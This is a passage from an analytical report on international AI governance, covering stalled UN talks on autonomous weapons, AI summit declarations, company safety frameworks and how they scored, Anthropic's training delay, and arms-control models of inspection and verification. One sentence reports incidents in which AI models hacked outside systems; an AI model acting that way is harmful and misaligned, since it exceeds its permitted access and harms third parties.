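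The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more guarded, saying in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The experts' previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they are to write the instrument itself. This is some progress, but it took three years, and states have again postponed the hardest question, the instrument's legal force, much as WHO's members postponed the pathogen annex.

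A different voting rule would not have solved this, because Russia and the United States object to binding limits on weapons they are developing and could refuse to join any treaty the majority adopted. The treaty's supporters could still go ahead in a smaller group, and Løvold thinks they will now have to pursue binding rules elsewhere.

### The Council of Europe convention: agreement through exemptions

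The Council of Europe's convention on AI shows that states can finish a binding text quickly if they leave enough out. The organisation's members, the EU and 11 other states negotiated it from 2022 to 2024. The United States, one of the 11, pressed for a convention that would bind only public bodies.

The final text applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures", which gives it wide discretion. Parties also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence and most early research are also excluded.

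These exemptions helped to bring in the United States, which signed in September 2024. Of the signatories, only the EU had ratified by October 2026. So the other parties have accepted a weaker text in exchange for an American signature that creates no specific duties. They would have done better to make the concession conditional on ratification, for example through an optional exemption available only to states that had ratified.

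### What poorer states may ask for in return for AI limits

A universal treaty limiting AI development would probably face a dispute like the one over pathogens, with poorer states asking for access to models, chips and training in return for accepting the limits. There are already signs of this. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, indicating that more than 150 countries have none of the data centres used for AI work.

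For now, governments can sign declarations despite this difference. Natorski (2025) finds in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that international texts on AI regularly present its opportunities alongside its risks. A government that mainly wants data centres and one that mainly wants safety tests can both sign such a text, but they would find it harder to agree on a treaty, because a treaty has to specify who pays for what.

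The comparison with the pathogen talks breaks down in a few places, and mostly to the disadvantage of poorer states.

Countries that cannot train frontier AI models have less to trade in negotiations over AI than in negotiations over pandemics. An outbreak can start anywhere, so every country may one day have a sample that the rest of the world needs. Very few countries could train a frontier model, and a treaty to limit the largest training runs could work for some years without most of the others. Richer states would have little immediate reason to offer those other countries benefits in return for their consent. That would change if advanced training became cheap enough to do in many more places, or if companies began moving data centres to countries outside the treaty, but by then it might be too late to bring those countries in.

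Sharing the benefits may also add to the danger, because handing over a frontier model could spread the abilities that the treaty was meant to contain, whereas donating a vaccine does not make a pandemic worse. States could reduce this problem by offering supervised use of models and computing time while keeping the chips and model files where they are. Poorer states may well see that as continued dependence. Even some richer states are uneasy about such dependence. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of the US-led Pax Silica group wanted reassurance about access to American models after Washington held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

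Offers of access are also worth less if the same thing is available elsewhere. Love argues that poorer countries lose bargaining power in the health talks when manufacturers can find a pathogen's sequence in another laboratory. Richer countries would have the same problem in AI talks when poorer ones can download a capable Chinese model for free. They would then have to offer things that are hard to copy, such as computing time, electricity supply or trained staff, which are expensive to provide.

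Camelli and de Mooij propose an AI roadmap with six annexes, including one on access to computing power, data and skills. They note that work on climate, migration and pandemics advanced only when governments combined scattered initiatives into one framework with annexes. The Pandemic Agreement is an awkward precedent, since its annex is holding it up. Much depends on whether the parts can take effect separately, as in the conventional weapons treaty, which has five protocols on different weapons and lets a state join some without the rest. An AI treaty built that way could start with incident reporting while states still argued about access to computing power. But poorer states would have good reason to resist, because they could lose their leverage over the part they wanted most.

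### The case for keeping universal forums

The usual argument for negotiating with every country is legitimacy. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that have no part in the existing international initiatives on AI governance. Governments are less likely to respect rules that a few rich states wrote without them, which matters because AI companies could one day build data centres in the excluded countries. But universal talks do not guarantee equal influence. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, recalled that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the pandemic talks while African countries might have one or two. The 47 countries of the Africa Group made up for this by negotiating together. They would need to do the same on AI, where expertise is probably even scarcer.

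Universal forums can also establish shared facts without settling what to do about them. Even if no treaty follows, the UN panel's report is useful because it gives governments without their own AI testers an account of the risks that comes from neither the US nor the Chinese government.

Amprou defends the Pandemic Agreement by arguing that an imperfect text is better than none because states can build on it. The nuclear test ban treaty supports this argument. It is not in force, but states built most of the global sensor network it calls for, and that network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. States would have had much less reason to build the network without an agreed text.

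The same approach would be riskier for AI. A nuclear explosion is the same event now as in 1996, so a text about it stays current, but a text with a training threshold would become outdated. Universal talks are better suited to provisions that would stay current for longer, such as a common definition of a serious incident, a duty to warn other states about one, and the terms on which poorer countries get access to computing power.

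## What non-binding declarations and company pledges have achieved

Governments can usually agree on a declaration even when they cannot agree on a treaty. They have issued one at each of four AI summits since 2023, and the leading AI companies have also signed several sets of pledges. These texts are not legally binding, but they can still change what companies and governments do.

Soft law, such as non-binding declarations and company pledges, can set a common standard. If a group of companies all promise to test new models for the same dangers, a company that skips the tests looks worse than its competitors, and its own safety staff can cite the promise when they argue for testing. This works only if the promise is specific enough that a company could break it. Soft law can also produce reports that outsiders can check, though companies usually write these themselves and choose what to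 leave out. It can also give legislators wording to make binding later, but this fails if no legislature acts, and companies that expect their promises to become enforceable may promise less.

### The summits and the Hiroshima code

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in a declaration on AI. *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (The Washington Post, 2023) called it the first clear international declaration on the technology. The signatories acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski) and agreed to study the risks together, but they set no limits or deadlines. Fortune (2024) later reported the complaint that the summit had been "worthy but toothless", and some summit participants wrote an open letter asking for enforceable rules instead.

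After the Bletchley Declaration, Britain and the United States set up the first government institutes for testing AI models, and a team of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio began to publish international reports on AI risks. The declaration probably deserves little credit for the British institute, which grew out of a taskforce that the government had created months earlier. It deserves more credit for the reports, because governments commissioned the first one at the Bletchley summit.

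A few days before Bletchley, the G7 group of rich democracies issued a code of conduct for AI developers, named after its Hiroshima summit. The code lists 11 actions in areas such as risk management and transparency. Unlike some national pledges, it had no company signatories, so for more than a year nobody could say who was following it. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, started publishing companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about the code, and 20 organisations took part in the first round. The shared questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but companies report on themselves. Tanner and colleagues note that officials updated the questionnaire in May 2026, and that the G7 leaders' texts a month later did not mention the process. Because companies answer partly for the recognition, this neglect could give them less reason to take part.

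The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most demanding pledges, and they came from companies. Sixteen signed at first and 20 eventually. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets out what they promised:

- to assess the risks of their most capable models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training;
- to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it;
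- to explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold;
- not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

They were also to publish a safety framework, a document setting out these thresholds and procedures, before the next summit.

That summit took place in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, for different reasons. US Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation, while the British government said that the text was too vague on global governance and did not address national security enough. The statement contained much less about dangerous models than the Bletchley declaration did.

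The United States and Britain again signed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China and more than 80 other countries and organisations. It dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits. Several companies separately promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models better across languages. These pledges would produce useful information, but they do not limit what anyone builds.

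The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while attention to catastrophic risk shrank. Part of the growth came from later hosts inviting more countries, but the pattern is still what one would expect if governments sign most readily when a text imposes no obligations on them.

### How companies scored

Researchers have scored companies against two sets of pledges. The earlier set dates from 2023, when the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting; Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company met them. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores.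 The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

For the Seoul pledges, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks that companies had published.

| | White House commitments | Seoul frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Yardstick | 30 indicators taken from the commitments | 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power |
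| Evidence | Companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 | The text of each framework |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Typical score | Mean 53% | Median 18% |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

The second column uses a much harder standard than the first, so the difference between them doesn't show that companies kept the White House pledges better than the Seoul ones. A company could do everything it promised in Seoul and still score badly compared with a nuclear operator.

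Some of the White House scores are also more generous than they look. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and so passed automatically. All 16 got credit for joining a forum to share information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. Companies can join a forum with little effort, so they will score high on pledges that count joining as compliance.

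Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security and sensibly kept quiet about it. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to disclose anything.

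More seriously, neither study has a baseline. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74% on the White House indicators, against 41% for the other ten companies. The pledges may have had more effect on those six, or those companies may already have been the most inclined to do what they pledged. The same selection problem makes treaty compliance hard to interpret.

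The Seoul signatories had agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, yet every company's framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". Meta's promise to stop development was clearer, but it applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could argue that it no longer applied once a competitor had released a similar model.

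Immature science does not explain all of these weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, such as risk committees and audits, where banks and airlines have long experience that AI companies could learn from.

### Publishing a framework and acting on it

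By late 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. But the pledge seems to have made some companies publish, because Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI all released frameworks in the first half of February 2025, as the deadline set in Seoul arrived.

It is much harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks, since most of the relevant decisions happen in private. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how an outside reviewer could check. The company, or a firm it hires, would turn each commitment into a specific control, such as a required sign-off before a training run, and the reviewer would test whether staff had carried it out. Auditors already do this in finance. Without specific controls, a reviewer has to decide what a vague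 commitment means before judging whether the company has kept it.

Few companies had promised anything of the kind. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. In February 2025 xAI's framework committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. By August xAI had dropped the testing commitment and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. It published no explanation that would let outsiders tell whether it had learned something or simply wanted more freedom. Anthropic made a bigger change in the third version of its policy, which removed its commitment to pause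 unilaterally. It published its reasons at length, which is better for accountability but does not restore the commitment.

The newest pledges provide for some outside checks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems. Trump described the one-page text as "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that companies would review risks internally and bring in outside auditors, and that their boards would then independently review the auditors' reports (*Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, The Hitavada, 2026).

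Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies still decide how far this oversight extends. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, which is more than they could see for most of the 2023 commitments. But they may not learn what the auditor had access to, which matters more than whether one was hired.

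### Anthropic's delay as a test of acting alone

A company can also restrain itself without waiting for its competitors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and no incident prompted it. The passage calls six weeks "very substantial" given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

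Forecasters expect the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. The main reason is presumably that Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay and then use the improvements in the delayed run.

Anthropic's second promise may do more. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The table gives estimates for such a wait, assuming developers keep to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

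| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a 60–90 day wait |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5–5 months, for a 60–90 day wait |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

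The estimates agree quite well, but they all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they would share any error in it. Gould and Bostock explain that the gains are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Amodei presents it as an experiment and a first small step.

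The delay shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety when no law requires it. It's weaker evidence that pledges bind companies, because Anthropic had already withdrawn its formal commitment to pause unilaterally, chose the timing and length of this delay itself, and could end it whenever it liked.

Much depends on whether other companies follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a responsible practice once they start losing recruits over it. According to the essay, Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps for everyone. But hosting an evaluator is a much smaller burden than a delay. A competitor that matched a six-week delay would give up part of its position,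 when it could instead gain on Anthropic by carrying on. Amodei seems to accept this, since the essay also calls for legislation. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the proposals include mandatory testing and blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

### Which pledges became law

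Of the companies' pledges, the promise to publish a safety framework has gone furthest toward becoming law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

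The EU's AI Act instead places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the Act in some other way. The promise to label AI-generated content has a counterpart in the Act's transparency rules, which took effect in August 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses by 16 months, so binding rules can be delayed too.

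Much less of the Seoul promise not to build a model whose risks a company cannot control has become binding. The EU code comes closest, since signatories agree not to proceed if they judge the risk unacceptable, but they propose the criteria themselves. California mainly requires a company to be open about its policy and follow it.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to make vague commitments. A company that writes "we will halt training" risks a fine if it carries on, but it could instead write "we may consider halting training" and promise almost nothing. The law may therefore enforce the most careful companies' promises most strictly. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Legislators could fix this by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU code partly does.

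### A success and a failure from nuclear arms control

Two informal arrangements between the United States and the Soviet Union suggest when unilateral restraint holds.

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The START treaty, signed two months before Bush's announcement, had taken nine years to negotiate. The presidents' pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, had no treaty text or inspections, yet the two sides took many thousands of warheads out of service.

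US officials later complained that Russia had not done all it had pledged, and Russia answered that its steps were gestures of goodwill and that it had no obligation to do more. The two sides could not settle the dispute because there was no verification and they had never agreed on numbers or on how to count them.

The earlier arrangement was a moratorium on nuclear tests, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so the next day. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. A series that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have done much of the preparation during the moratorium.

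What each side wanted explains the difference better than verification does. The testing moratorium collapsed even though it was easier to monitor, since a large nuclear test is easy to detect and outsiders could hardly see what happened to a warhead in storage. By 1991 both armed forces had little use for many of these short-range weapons, and both governments feared losing control of them as the Soviet Union broke up. In 1961 the Soviet leadership wanted new weapons and had to test them. Reversing course was also easier in 1961, because a state can resume testing within weeks if it is ready, but it has to rebuild a dismantled warhead.

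A voluntary pause in AI training looks more like the test moratorium, because companies badly want the next model, can restart training at once, and would continue their research during the pause. Pledges to give up things that companies or armed forces barely value are more likely to hold, even without inspectors, but they would reduce the danger less. The 1991 example would be more relevant if an accident or a theft convinced rivals that a certain kind of model was a liability to its owner.

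### Does soft law delay binding rules or prepare them?

Critics worry that pledges reduce the pressure on governments to act. A government can point to a signing ceremony as proof of action, and companies can argue that a law would be premature while they are still carrying out their pledges. Events in the United States partly support this view. Companies made their first pledges to the White House in 2023, and by late 2026 Congress had still not made them binding. The executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release, but expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. Basu describes the September accord as formalising self-regulation. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", though Amodei called the accord only "a start".

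Others see pledges as preparation for binding rules. California could require frameworks in 2025 partly because a dozen companies had already written them, which made it harder to argue that the task was impossible. The nuclear test moratorium also fits this view. It failed as a pledge, but two years later the same three governments signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground.

Neither side can prove how the pledges affected Congress, because nobody knows what it would have done without them. The same companies made the same promises everywhere, but the results differed by jurisdiction. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any of these pledges, and California legislated while Congress did not. This suggests that domestic politics largely determines whether a law passes, and that pledges have more influence on what it contains.

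No international legislature exists to turn the Bletchley or Seoul texts into law, so they become binding only where a parliament or state assembly chooses to act. California and the EU can bind companies that operate in their markets, but not a developer that stays out of both or another government's military programme.

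## Why rivals refuse the inspections that would catch cheating

A government can limit a rival's military programme only by agreement, and sending inspectors is the most direct way to check that the rival is complying. But governments often refuse to let inspectors near their most sensitive work, even when they have no violation to hide. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

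Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom limit their weapons mainly because rivals refuse inspections. Arms races are very expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to stop. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But a state could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect its weapons, so its refusal to do so also needs explaining.

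Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each round, the first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest secretly in weapons. The second has some chance of detecting the investment through its own intelligence, and a better chance if the first state is open. But openness can also improve the watching state's prospects in a war or an arms race. A deal therefore has to meet two requirements:

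- **Transparency.** Detection must be likely enough that cheating does not pay.
- **Security.** Monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

Two rival states can reach an agreement without inspections if satellites and spies reveal enough to catch cheating. Otherwise, they need a level of openness that would expose cheating without endangering the security of the state being inspected, and such a level may not exist.

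If inspections didn't threaten the inspected state's security, the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and however slow the response would be. With good enough monitoring, the inspecting state would be no worse off facing a cheater than it would have been without a deal, and a deal that held would save both sides the cost of arming. So deals fail because the inspected state can't trust the inspecting state with what it learns.

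### A simple version with numbers

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a state would gain G by cheating undetected and lose L if inspectors caught it, and that they would catch it with probability p. It complies when the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

pL ≥ (1 − p)G, which gives a minimum detection probability of p* = G/(G + L).

If G is 6 and L is 4, p* is 0.6. Inspections also expose the inspected state's secrets, a loss of S(p). This loss rises steeply with p, because inspectors have to look in more sensitive places to become more certain. A state that values the agreement at B will accept inspections only if S(p*) is less than B. The table compares two inspection methods when B is 3.

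| | Revealing method | Less revealing method |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in lost secrets, S(p) | 10p² | 4p² |
| Cost at p* = 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.44 |
| Is there a deal? | No | Yes |
| Highest detection probability the state would accept | About 0.55 | About 0.87 |
| Largest temptation G that a deal could withstand | About 4.8 | About 26 |

The last row matters most for AI. Stricter limits usually make cheating more rewarding, so a less revealing method lets states agree on stricter limits and also makes the original deal possible. Harsher punishment would also help, since raising L from 4 to 5 lowers p* to about 0.55 and brings the cost of the revealing method just below 3.

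*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses similar reasoning to study a pause in frontier AI development by two rival countries. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a state gains 0.7 if it cheats undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. At that rate, a state that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time, which other governments might find unacceptable.

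In Gan's model, monitoring also has to become more intensive as the pause continues. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that broke the pause could catch up with the leader in 12 months at the start but in less than six after two years. In the main example, after about 19 months, adequate monitoring takes more resources than the agreement is worth. Gan counts only those resources and leaves out secrets lost through monitoring, so a real agreement might become unworkable sooner.

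### Evidence from past negotiations

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies, partly because factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspections could have detected this, as Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown, but Britain opposed them. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how far the country had run down its military stocks. The head of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers worried that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

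The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can overcome the problem. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Negotiators knew that this would miss some violations, but it was enough for a deal because it revealed much less of each side's secret information, like the move from 10p² to 4p² in the table.

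Coe and Vaynman also apply their theory to Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even after suspending his weapons programmes, because inspections might have exposed the arrangements that protected him from a coup.

These cases make the theory credible, but they don't establish how often it explains a failure. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they cover account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures only the races' size, and other causes may have contributed to each. Officials' stated reasons are also imperfect evidence, since secrecy is a respectable excuse for rejecting a deal that a government dislikes for other reasons.

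The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives more weight to a change in the rockets. American intelligence could already find the main Soviet launch sites in 1962, but military and civilian rockets used the same boosters and pads. By the early 1970s, the military rockets were in underground silos and looked quite different from the civilian ones.

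### Why dual-use technology is harder to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. The second is how deeply the armed forces and the economy have integrated the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would find. They classified 24 weapons technologies on both properties and compared the results with the record of arms control.

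| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range rockets since about 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships and combat aircraft: limits checked from a distance or by restricted inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

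Nuclear power shows why it matters how much an inspection reveals about a country's military. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But inspecting a civilian plant reveals little about a country's armed forces. In the 1960s, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

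Anti-satellite weapons were much harder to limit. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and during talks on a ban, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. By then satellites also supported ordinary military operations and commercial services. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections close enough to verify a ban could disclose too much. Repeated talks failed.

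Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a category they call the "dead zone". Inspectors would need to examine a system's inner workings to know its purpose, and that knowledge could expose many other military and commercial systems. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail, and suggest that states regulate how they use AI instead of what they possess. Other states could observe some uses without inspections, but could respond only after the damage was done.

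This forecast is too confident. The data set excludes technologies, such as microprocessors, that improve weapons but are not weapons themselves, and Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as largely that kind of technology. Technologies can also move between their categories, as the rockets did. Hatz describes a proposal by Hickey to use technical means to make permitted AI systems easier to distinguish from restricted ones.

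Inspectors need to distinguish military from civilian AI only if the rules treat them differently. A cap on all training runs above a certain size would apply whatever the model was for. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that states could have banned all motor vehicles between the wars, including civilian ones. That would have been easier to verify, but the economic cost could have been enormous. A cap on all large training runs would also sacrifice civilian benefits, which lowers B, so it makes most sense if governments think the largest models are dangerous whoever owns them.

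### What an inspector could learn about AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists model weights, algorithms, and training and user data among the AI industry's most sensitive information. Weights are probably the worst thing to lose, because an inspector who copies them has the model, while one who examines a missile still has to build it. Training methods could help a rival get more from its own chips, and user data could expose companies and private individuals.

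Inspecting military computing is also dangerous because records of what an army runs on its chips could reveal its plans, and the chips' locations could help an enemy choose targets. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that inspectors would want these locations to confirm that every chip is where the state says it is.

Inspectors would not need most of this information. To enforce a cap on training runs, they would need to know how much computation each run used, and perhaps nothing about what the model learned. To enforce a limit on dangerous abilities, they would need reliable test results but not a copy of the weights. Researchers are therefore working on methods that would check confidential data and report only whether a state had complied. Harack and colleagues think such methods could make the trade-off workable for most of the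 agreements they studied, though not for detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but might be able to after a few years of serious work. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies are still unbuilt or untested.

How much a government loses from an inspection also depends on what its rival already knows. Harack and colleagues note that an inspection reveals nothing new if the rival's spies have already obtained the same information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes AI companies' security as unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Inspections may therefore reveal fewer new secrets than governments assume, although a government that believed this would probably try to improve security before allowing them.

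Less revealing checks at known data centres would solve only part of the problem, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the place where detection is least likely. If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden training run at a declared site but a 30% chance of finding a secret site, the state would use a secret site and face a 30% chance of discovery. Searching for secret sites could also be more intrusive, since inspectors might have to enter military bases where the state says there is nothing to inspect.

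### Where the model is too simple

Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single decision-maker. They argue that domestic opposition to arms control mostly results from the trade-off, because hawks demand more inspection than the other side can accept. But their account of the 1987 missile treaty suggests that domestic politics can also change how severe the trade-off seems. Soviet leaders became willing to accept inspections partly because they concluded that their military was using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. An AI company could likewise present a commercial secret as a matter of national security, and a government might lack the expertise to tell the difference.

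Domestic politics also affects the punishment for cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If this reluctance halved L from 4 to 2 in the illustration, p* would rise to 0.75. The less revealing method would still allow a deal, at a cost of 2.25, but the revealing one would cost about 5.6.

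NIPP (2025) claims that a country that wants to preserve the existing order cannot achieve meaningful arms control with rivals that want to overturn it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a hostile state complies if cheating would be quickly detected and punished. This answers NIPP's claim well for a state already considering a deal, but hostility may also prevent talks from starting. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that researchers need to ask why adversaries negotiate at all before they ask how to enforce an agreement.

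Adding more countries makes the calculation harder. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results hold when both sides can arm, but their model has only two states. Suppose that, under the less revealing method, a state loses 1.44 for each rival whose inspectors it admits. With two rivals it loses 2.88, just below the agreement's value of 3, and with three it loses 4.32. A wider agreement might be worth more, and a neutral inspectorate could limit what each rival learns. But every member would have to trust the inspectorate to report violations impartially and to keep out spies.

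The simple version also assumes that everyone can recognise cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives the example of a rule that a model must score below some threshold on tests of its ability to do AI research. But evaluators cannot yet establish the limits of what a model can do, so a model that passes may turn out to be more capable after someone finds a better way to use it. The other parties might then accuse its owner of cheating, even though neither side had known the model could do more.

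False accusations make compliance less attractive, because a state may suffer the punishment even if it obeys. With a false-alarm probability of q, the minimum detection probability becomes (G + qL)/(G + L). If q is 10%, the loss from the less revealing method plus the expected loss from false alarms is about 2.0, and the state is still better off accepting the deal. If q is 30%, the total is about 3.3, and the state is better off refusing. Negotiators could reduce false alarms by limiting something that inspectors can measure directly, such as the computation used in training, but some dangerous models might fall below the limit.

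## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without verification

In 1972 governments avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving them out of the Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons. The convention is the nearest precedent for an AI agreement that depends on a state's intentions, or on abilities that outsiders can hardly observe. The Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, violated it on an enormous scale, but no government today admits to having biological weapons.

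### A definition based on purpose

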